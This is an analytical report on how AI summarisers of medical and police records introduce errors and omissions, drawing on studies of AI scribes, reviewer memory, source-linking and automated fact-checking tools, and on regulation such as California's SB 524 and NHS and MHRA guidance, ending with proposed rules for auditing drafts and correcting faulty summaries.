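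| Average score | Model draft, edited by a doctor | Doctor alone | Model draft, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The doctors added a great deal to the model's drafts, and the edited drafts did better than documents doctors wrote alone, though for discharge summaries the difference could be due to chance. Only one expert scored each case. The trial also did not count the errors the editing doctors missed, so a well-written document with one wrong date could still have scored highly.

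*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes the second experiment, in which six emergency physicians at a large South Korean hospital wrote notes on 50 test cases, first without a model's help and then with it. The assisted notes were more correct than the manual ones (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5), according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. But they were less complete than the model's unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34). The physicians may have cut details deliberately to keep the notes short. Even so, review can introduce omissions as well as remove errors.

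These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Could they count missed errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Paediatric trial | Errors in drafts and in the final versions | Yes, for two types of error |
| NYU Langone | Edited AI text and edited physicians' text | No, only which version seemed more accurate |
| Stanford | Doctors' own reports on unedited drafts | No |
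| Kyoto | Overall scores with and without review | No |

Researchers have to know where the errors are before a review starts to measure how well reviewers catch them. Of these four studies, only the paediatric trial reported how many errors of a given type the reviewers removed and how many they left. Its findings are consistent with the low harm at Stanford and the better scores in Kyoto. Reviewers can improve a draft substantially and remove most of its invented details, yet still leave many small changes in place, most of which may never hurt anyone.

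That is somewhat reassuring for a hospital, which can consider averages, but less helpful to a doctor facing discipline for the one change that hurt someone. If most trained clinicians would have missed the same wrong expansion, missing it is weak evidence of carelessness.

### Reviewers who were there

A doctor checking a scribe's note should notice changes more easily because they were at the consultation. But an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, posted in September 2026, suggests that reading a summary can change what a witness remembers. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the method.

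The researchers used two almost identical 25-second animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. One had a stop sign and the other a yield sign, the American equivalent of "give way". Participants watched one clip, then one or two days later read a summary of it and took a test with two possible answers to each question. Among people whose summary matched the clip, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the other sign.

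Someone who had never seen the clip could have guessed correctly half the time. The misled group did slightly worse, so forgetting alone cannot explain the result. They still remembered at least part of the scene, since 96.6% of participants correctly recalled whether it took place by day or by night. Many of them seem to have replaced one detail with the version they had just read.

The researchers put the wrong sign into the summaries on purpose, so the experiment shows how a plausible error can affect a reader but doesn't measure how often AI tools make one. In a separate test, they asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the clips, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. A witness would surely notice that omission, but a changed road sign is closer to the small distortions that reviewers miss.

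Some of the 39-point gap may also come from the accurate summaries, which reminded people of the right answer. And the participants were answering questions about a cartoon, with nothing at stake. A doctor reviewing a note on the same day might be less likely to accept a false detail, because she knows that scribes make mistakes and cares about the patient. No one has repeated the experiment with doctors and their own consultations, so the size of the effect in a clinic is unknown.

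The timing of the doctor's review is worrying, though. In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns ran similar experiments with slides of a car accident and found that misleading information distorted memory more when it came just before the memory test than just after the slides. A doctor using a scribe reads the draft just before checking it against their memory of the consultation. If the patient mentioned three weeks of pain and the draft has two, the doctor may sincerely remember two.

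If a patient later disputes the note, the doctor's memory may agree with it partly because the doctor read it. This makes the signature of someone who was present weaker evidence than it seems. A doctor who jots down the main facts before opening the draft has something independent to compare it with. A recording is even better, if the hospital keeps it.

### Links from each statement to its source

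After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note. A busy doctor has no time to search a chart for one date, and the links address that problem. NYU Langone had not tested whether the links help reviewers catch errors.

Duke Health in North Carolina ran the most detailed trial of a tool with links. Its tool, Scout, searches a patient's record and answers questions about it. Each claim in an answer links to its source, and for claims based on notes, an "evidence card" shows the relevant passage. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues gave 20 doctors and other clinical staff ten cases each, such as preparing a patient's history for a meeting of cancer specialists. Participants did five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, in random order. The researchers excluded anyone who already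 knew the patients, so participants could not rely on memory.

With Scout, the typical time per case fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, including the time participants spent verifying the answers. Senior physicians then scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61), which met the researchers' standard, set in advance, that any loss be less than half a point. Completeness was 0.84 points higher.

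This is good evidence that people can work faster with a linked tool without a general loss of accuracy. It doesn't show that the links were responsible, because nobody used a version of Scout without them. The tool may have made few errors. Rare failures can also be hard to see in average scores. If one of the 100 Scout cases had fallen from 9 points to 2 because of a reversed instruction, the average would have dropped by only 0.07.

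Participants rated their own performance slightly worse when they used Scout, although the senior physicians did not. Gao and colleagues suggest this was because people are more confident in information they find themselves, and because participants had little practice with the tool. Automation bias would normally make people too confident, so a tool that leaves reviewers a little uneasy could be safer than one that reassures them.

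The summary for Mrs K's GP included an instruction to restart warfarin before a test on 24 May. If an evidence card beside that sentence had shown the source text, "Do not restart it before the repeat blood test on 14 May", the GP could easily have seen that both the instruction and the date were wrong. But no card would have mentioned Mrs K's slow clotting, because cards are linked to sentences in the summary and the summary left it out.

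A link can also support a claim that is no longer right. When the Duke researchers examined a sample of Scout's answers, they found, among other problems, outdated information that newer notes contradicted. A careful reader who followed the link would find an old note that agreed with the answer, and might stop looking. Lawyers face the same problem when their research tool links to a real judgment that a later court has overruled.

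### Software that checks the summary

A computer program can compare every claim in a summary with the record and doesn't get tired. Gao and colleagues adapted a method called VeriFact, which works in three steps:

1. A model splits the text into separate claims.
2. A second prompt asks a model, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whether the patient's chart supports each claim.
3. The model labels each unsupported claim as a "hallucination" if the chart has no basis for it, or as an "inaccuracy" if the chart contradicts it.

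Across 70 of Scout's answers, the checker reported 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, which correspond roughly to fabrication and distortion. It found neither in 47 of the answers. The researchers then manually checked every claim in the answers for five patients.

| Checker's verdict | Claims | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | All 170 had support in the chart |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 had support, 6 did not meet the standard |

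Two of those six claims were true but lacked a proper citation, so at most four of the 17 warnings pointed to a factual error. Even with so many false alarms, the checker could be useful, because a person would have had to look up 17 claims instead of 187. But reviewers who find most warnings baseless may start dismissing them, and would then miss real errors again.

The checker caught all six problems in this sample, but six are too few to show that it rarely misses one. A checker that misses 40% of such problems would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six. When published error rates rely on an automated checker, people therefore need to check both the warnings and the passed claims by hand.

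Some false alarms occurred because the checker failed to find the supporting passage, even though Scout had cited the right information. In other cases, the checker flagged missing details that the user had not asked for, or marked a correct paraphrase as a change of meaning.

Paraphrase is the hardest of these problems because a summary is supposed to use new words. A strict checker may flag "a blood thinner" as a change from "warfarin", while a lenient one may accept "pneumonia" for "possible pneumonia" because both refer to the same illness. In Fox and colleagues' audit of AI scribes, a softer instruction raised the share of possible errors that a model accepted from 9.3% to 79.0%. Someone has to choose how strict the checker should be, and the right standard for a drug dose may be wrong for a description of a patient's mood.

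Splitting the text can also remove the meaning that needed checking. For example, a record might state that a woman started new tablets after a fall, while the summary states that she fell after starting them. A crude checker would split the summary into "she fell" and "she started new tablets", find support for both, and miss the reversal. A doctor reading the summary could then blame the tablets and stop them. A better checker would also check the order of events as a separate claim. Researchers at NYU Langone, and others at Guy's and St Thomas' in London, found that models often made errors about the timing of events.

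Omissions need a different method. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, about the tool in Stanford's pilot, uses a "jury" of several models to check whether a summary includes the important facts. The paper reports that such a jury can reliably reproduce experts' judgments, which is encouraging for hospitals that want to test a tool on many records. But someone must first decide which facts belong in the summary, and that takes medical judgment that a ward rarely has time to write down for every patient.

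A person and a checker together should catch more errors than either alone, provided they don't overlook the same ones. If a checker had caught 80% of the 16 wrong expansions that clinicians left in the paediatric trial, about three would have remained. But abbreviations could easily fool both. A model that reads "MS" in a chart as multiple sclerosis when writing a summary may read it the same way when checking one, and then report that the chart supports the claim. A simpler program might do better by highlighting each abbreviation the model expanded and showing the original letters beside it, so that the clinician who knows the patient can decide what they mean.

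## How oversight could trace and correct changes to a record

Reviewers and checking software will miss some changes. Someone then has to work out how each one happened, because otherwise nobody can divide the blame fairly between a doctor and a software company. The inquiry into the child protection report in Victoria had this problem because it could not see the worker's ChatGPT prompts.

### What to keep

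An investigator needs six things to reconstruct a change. The table shows what each would reveal about Mrs K's discharge summary, which had the wrong date for a blood test and an instruction for her GP to restart warfarin before the test.

| What to keep | What it would show about Mrs K's summary |
|---|---|
| The version of the source record that the tool read | Whether the note gave 14 May at that moment, or someone corrected it later |
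| The passages that the software gave the model | Whether the model ever received the sentence about slow clotting |
| The model's version and instructions | Which other patients' summaries came from the same setup |
| The model's first draft | Whether the model wrote "24 May" |
| Each edit, with the editor's name and the time | Whether a doctor introduced this error, or removed others |
| The final text | What the GP read |

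Storing the drafts and their source passages takes little space. A 300-word draft takes up about two kilobytes, so a million drafts fit into two gigabytes. The source passages are longer, but a log can link to a saved version of a note instead of copying it. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because a hacker could steal any extra copy of a chart or case file. An institution can reduce that risk by limiting who may open the drafts and deleting them when it deletes the final record.

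*Activated, Not Audited* (Idem Labs, 2026) says that the logs in most US hospitals are not detailed enough to separate the AI's words from the clinician's changes. It gives no figures for this claim, and Idem Labs has an interest in finding gaps because it sells audits of these AI tools.

### Why running the tool again does not recover the draft

A hospital that has deleted a draft might hope to get it back by repeating the request. But models usually choose each word partly at random. Suppose that at every step a second run has a 99% chance of choosing the same word as the first. The chance of getting an identical 300-word draft is then

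0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The differences can affect the meaning as well as the wording, as they often did when Epic's summariser regenerated its chart summaries.

Software can make the model choose the most probable word every time, but the result may still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Companies process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything after that word may change too.

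By the time anyone investigates, Mrs K's chart will contain newer notes, and the maker may have replaced the model or rewritten its standing instructions.

Repeated runs could still help Mrs K show that the product is defective. If 30 of 100 new summaries reversed the warfarin instruction, that would be good evidence that the tool is prone to this error. It would not prove that the original draft contained the error, because a doctor could have added it while editing.

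### Draft One and California's law on police reports

Draft One, a product from the police technology company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a model to write the narrative of the police report. The officer edits the draft, signs an acknowledgement and submits the report.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not save its original drafts. An Axon product manager had told police that this was "by design", because the company did not want to cause "disclosure headaches" for prosecutors and its customers. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not the draft's contents.

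Some police forces could not list the reports written with Draft One. The force in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a four-month period because it put a searchable disclosure in each one.

Axon's defence was that an officer who uses a word processor does not have to save every draft. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas Draft One adds a second. Suppose a suspect said "yeah" to show that he was listening, and the report records this as agreement with the accusation. The recording can reveal the error, but without the model's draft nobody can tell whether the officer misrepresented the suspect or failed to notice the model's mistake. A dishonest officer could therefore blame the software.

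California responded with Senate Bill 524, which the California Public Defenders Association sponsored. Kate Chatfield, who heads the association, argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives often "become the default truth", even when they contain errors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

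The law covers reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, sets out four main duties:

- The report must name each AI program and disclose that AI wrote all or part of the text.
- The officer must sign to verify that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The police force must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
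- For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer should not be able to attribute to the officer a sentence the officer deleted.

According to the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required police to keep every draft. The final law still allows someone to compare the AI's text with the signed report, but if a supervisor also edited the report, the comparison won't show who made each change. The law also doesn't require police to record which version of the model they used.

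The loss of the officer's own input is a more serious gap. Before Draft One writes anything, an officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the system does not store these details, although the audit trail shows that the officer provided some. If the draft states that a suspect reached for a knife and nothing on the recording supports this, the officer may have added it or the model may have invented it, and the saved draft does not show which.

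The law seems to have led Axon to change its product. Axon announced a feature for December 2025 that saves original drafts, and linked it to new legislation. The feature is available only in the United States and is off until a force turns it on. Forces can also choose to delete drafts along with the recordings. The guide warns against this if they keep reports longer than recordings, and a Californian force that ignored the warning could break the law.

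### NHS England's guidance on AI scribes

In April 2025 NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, published *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. The guidance treated AI scribes that only transcribe a consultation differently from those that also summarise it. The law firm Burges Salmon explained that generative processing such as summarising could make a scribe a medical device. The trade site PharmiWeb read the guidance more strictly, as requiring every summarising tool to register as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class.

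This distinction roughly matched the difference between copying words and rewording them. Transcription software also makes mistakes, such as transcribing "fifty" as "fifteen", but anyone can check a transcript against the recording word by word. A summary also involves choices about what to keep and how to phrase it.

The distinction no longer decides whether a scribe is a medical device. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published guidance on these tools. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* says that a tool intended solely to summarise a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Neither is one that drafts a discharge letter from a patient's record, if a clinician reviews the letter and the tool adds no recommendations of its own. NHS England has since revised its guidance to leave decisions about whether a tool is a medical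 device to the MHRA.

The MHRA describes hallucination as a well-known behaviour of generative AI and expects makers to design against it. But whether a product is legally a medical device depends on the purpose its maker gives it. In one of the MHRA's examples, an AI scribe counts as a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". An identical scribe without that claim does not count as one, although it would be just as likely to change a dose.

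Makers of medical devices must monitor them after they go on sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, according to NHS England's current guidance. Makers of scribes that only summarise have no such duty under device law, though a separate NHS safety standard still applies to them.

Hospitals have to fill much of this gap. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter signed jointly with the MHRA, says that staff remain responsible for reviewing what a scribe writes. It says hospital boards should make sure staff know how to report incidents, and that contracts let the hospital audit the tool and deal with new risks when the maker updates its model. The guidance also suggests asking how long a supplier keeps recordings, transcripts and outputs, which a hospital would need to know before it could investigate an error.

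In October 2026 the UK government accepted 44 recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. They include monitoring AI medical devices throughout their use. If that monitoring covers only medical devices, it will miss the scribes that the MHRA has just excluded from that category.

### Summaries as evidence in US courts

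American courts dealt with summaries of long records well before AI. A fraud trial might involve 50,000 bank transactions, too many for a jury to read. Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove what such records contain. The party must let the other side examine the originals or copies, and the judge can order the party to produce them in court.

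An amendment in December 2024 clarified that such a summary is itself evidence, whether or not the originals are in evidence. Jurors may therefore decide a case without seeing the originals. The main protection is that the opposing party, which has good reason to look for errors, can check the originals. Courts also commonly expect a witness who prepared or supervised the summary to explain it.

A hospital could borrow part of this approach by giving patients both the summary and the notes behind it. Mrs K knew the hospital had told her to stop taking warfarin, so she might have spotted the reversed instruction. But many patients are too ill to compare the documents or would not understand them, and they have no lawyer to check for them. AI also weakens the protection that a witness provides, because an accountant can explain why she left a transaction out of a table, but someone who prompted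 a model may not know why the model left one out.

In August 2025 the federal judiciary also published a draft rule on machine-generated evidence, Rule 707, for public comment. The rule would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and the same material would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The output would have to meet the standard for experts, including sufficient data and reliable methods that fit the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

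Many summaries would probably fall outside that draft because, unlike an estimate of a car's speed, they don't call for an expert's opinion. A paralegal could summarise a suspect's phone records, for example. A party offering an AI summary of those records would still have to satisfy Rule 1006 and, if challenged, show that the tool produces accurate results. None of these rules helps a defendant who pleads guilty because of a faulty police report, since no court tests the report as evidence.

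### Five possible changes to the rules

Lawmakers, regulators and buyers could go further in several ways. The changes below would cost different parties money or time.

| Change | Who would bear it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| End exemptions for tools that reword records | Makers, and buyers through higher prices | Safety documents and slower product launches |
| Set minimum faithfulness scores for each type of error | Makers, and whoever runs the test | Expert marking of hundreds or thousands of summaries |
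| Compare drafts with final records | Institutions, with logs from makers | Staff time |
| Show critical values directly | Makers or hospital software teams | Connections to each data system |
| Notify everyone who received a faulty summary | Institutions, and makers for widespread faults | Tracking recipients and contacting them |

### Ending exemptions for tools that reword records

Several rules exempt tools that only prepare or display information. Under this change, a tool that rewords a record would no longer be exempt just because its maker calls its task administrative. The MHRA would have to treat the two identical scribes in its examples the same way.

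The best objection to a new legal label is that it would not necessarily lead to anyone testing the summaries. In Great Britain, makers certify most Class I devices themselves, and outside certification begins with Class IIa. Makers may also ignore the label. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* describes a November 2025 search for AI scribes on sale to UK clinicians, done while the earlier NHS guidance was still in place. The search found 118 products, of which only nine explicitly claimed Class I status. That number is very low, even though some of the others may only have transcribed speech.

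Ending the exemptions would help most after a product goes on sale, because makers would then have to report serious incidents. It would also burden small services such as the website that summarises council meetings. A narrower rule could cover only tools whose summaries inform decisions about a particular person's treatment, rights or money.

### Minimum scores for each type of error

A minimum score for accuracy would have kept at least the worst AI scribes off Ontario's approved list. Separate minimums for doses, negations, dates and omissions would be better, because a tool can have a high average and still be dangerously weak in one category. Suppose a test contains 1,000 claims, including 50 drug doses, and a tool gets ten claims wrong, all of them doses. It scores 99% overall but gets one dose in five wrong.

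Checking whether a tool meets a strict minimum standard for accuracy requires a large test. To show with 95% confidence that a tool makes serious errors in fewer than one note in a thousand, testers would need to check 2,995 notes and find no serious errors.

More fundamentally, the score depends on how strict the markers are, as Fox and colleagues' audit showed. A rule would therefore have to define an error as carefully as it set the passing score. Testers would also have to keep the test records secret so that makers could not train their tools on them. Ontario's experience shows the danger of having no minimum score, but not how many errors a minimum would prevent.

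A US federal rule requires makers of certified health-record software to publish 31 facts about certain predictive tools, and Idem Labs argues that the rule covers chart summaries. A proposal from December 2025 would remove that requirement.

### Comparing drafts with final records

An audit can compare three texts:

- Comparing the source with the draft shows which errors the model made.
- Comparing the draft with the final text shows what the reviewer changed.
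- Comparing the source with the final text shows which errors reached readers.

The second comparison cannot reveal an error that the reviewer left in place, though institutions may be tempted to make only that one because software can do it automatically. Counting edits is even less informative. Draft One has an optional setting that requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of a draft's words. Moving words counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement by rearranging sentences while leaving a false statement untouched.

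Three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University in Taiwan already keep much of the evidence needed to trace changes. In October 2024 they added Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to the software in which nurses write handover notes for the next shift. The software saves each draft and the version the nurse approves. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 320,000 notes in three months. Nurses revised between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month.

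These figures show that nurses did not simply approve every draft, but not how many errors they fixed, because the researchers did not classify the changes. A nurse might have corrected a wrong result or added something the patient had just said. The researchers plan to compare the drafts with the final notes.

The cost of auditing looks manageable. At ten minutes per note, checking 300 notes a month would take 50 hours. Chen and colleagues valued nurses' time at $10 an hour, so the audit would cost about $500 a month. By their estimate, the tool saved the three hospitals time worth at least $4,700 a month and cost them about $1,900 to $2,500 in model fees. A doctor's time would cost much more, and auditors might need longer for a complicated patient.

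Makers may have to provide some of the data. Axon (2025) described a process that compares Draft One's text with the final police report and stores the results. Such comparisons are therefore technically possible, even though Draft One did not give police the original drafts at the time.

Staff may reasonably object that managers will use audits to punish them. Disciplining nurses for every missed error would encourage them to hide mistakes or rewrite drafts unnecessarily to look careful. Auditors could reduce this risk by reporting patterns to managers without names and looking at an individual's edits only after a serious incident.

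### Showing critical values directly

The Taiwanese hospitals also stopped using the model to organise patients' vital signs, because Chen and colleagues noticed during early testing that it sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. Such an average can hide a fever. If a patient's readings were 36.8, 37.0 and 39.4 °C, the average would be 37.7 °C, and a nurse might not realise how high the last reading was.

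The researchers told the model to use only the values it received, and nurses had to check every note. They still considered the risk unacceptable. The software now displays the recorded vital signs directly, while the model continues to summarise text such as radiology reports. The researchers thought the model was more reliable at summarising text but did not formally measure its accuracy.

They did not publish error rates from before and after the change either. But the case for direct display depends less on statistics than the other proposals do. A program that copies the value in a field does not generate a new one, so it should not turn 14 May into 24 May. It can still show an old value or the wrong patient's, but hospitals already have to guard against those errors in ordinary record software.

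The main limitation is that many critical facts are written as sentences rather than entered in fields. A number cannot express "Do not restart it before the repeat blood test." The software could quote that sentence exactly, but something would have to select it, and a later note might have replaced the instruction.

Direct display would still have helped Mrs K. Hospitals usually store blood test results as data, so the software could have shown her GP the abnormal clotting result beside the summary, which omitted it. It could also have shown the date of her next test if that was in the appointments system. The model would have to stop restating these values in its own text, or readers might see two different dates and have to guess which was right.

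### Notifying everyone who received a faulty summary

Correcting the hospital's copy does not help a GP who has already saved the old summary. European data protection law requires organisations to pass on many corrections to recipients. A broader duty could require them to look for other affected people without waiting for a complaint.

In two precedents, the department in Victoria notified the people affected by its faulty report, and a Vermont court made a lawyer disclose a false quotation in other pending cases.

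If a fault affected many institutions, the tool's maker would need to start the correction process. Suppose the maker discovered that an update had caused the tool to drop the word "not" from summaries. It could tell every hospital which version was faulty. Each hospital could then find the summaries that version produced, check them and contact the recipients. A hospital that had not recorded the version would have to search through far more summaries.

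The strongest objection is that people would receive too many notices. At the error rate in Fox and colleagues' audit, a hospital that produced 10,000 notes a month would have to correct more than 3,000, and GPs would soon stop reading the notices. A duty to notify would work better if it covered only errors that could affect someone's treatment, rights or money. Institutions might then classify awkward errors as minor, so an outside auditor should check a sample of those decisions. The Victorian and Vermont cases show that notification is possible, but not how much harm it prevents.

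### Dividing the duties over one faulty summary

Suppose a hospital's tool drafted Mrs K's summary, a doctor there signed it, and the hospital sent it to her GP and pharmacy. The GP restarted the warfarin, and she had a serious bleed.

Everyone who holds a copy has a duty to correct it, whoever caused the error. The hospital should send a corrected summary and tell Mrs K what happened. The GP and the pharmacy should replace their copies and warn anyone they passed the summary to. None of them should wait for an investigation, because another doctor might act on the old instruction in the meantime.

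The hospital is best placed to explain the error if it kept the draft, the edits and the passages the model received. The maker may also have to help, because it knows what changed in the latest version and whether other hospitals have reported the same fault. Their findings could determine who pays.

| What the investigation finds | Who can explain the error | Who might compensate Mrs K |
|---|---|---|
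| The model reversed the instruction and the doctor missed it | The hospital and the maker | The hospital, the maker or both |
| The draft was right, but the doctor introduced the error | The hospital | The hospital, as the doctor's employer |
| The hospital's settings hid the latest note from the model | The hospital | The hospital |
| The maker's update caused the software to skip the latest note | The maker | The maker, and perhaps the hospital if it ignored a warning |
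| Nobody kept the draft | Perhaps nobody | Probably the hospital, because its doctor signed the summary |

The GP might also have to pay a share if a careful doctor would have questioned the instruction. That would depend partly on whether the GP could see the hospital's original note.

In England, a hospital may have to compensate a patient even when the model's supplier was at fault. NHS England warns that a claim may fall to the hospital trust if nobody can establish who else is liable, or if the supplier does not have enough insurance. The trust can try to recover the money through its contract with the supplier, but without the model's first draft it would struggle to prove that the model wrote the harmful sentence.
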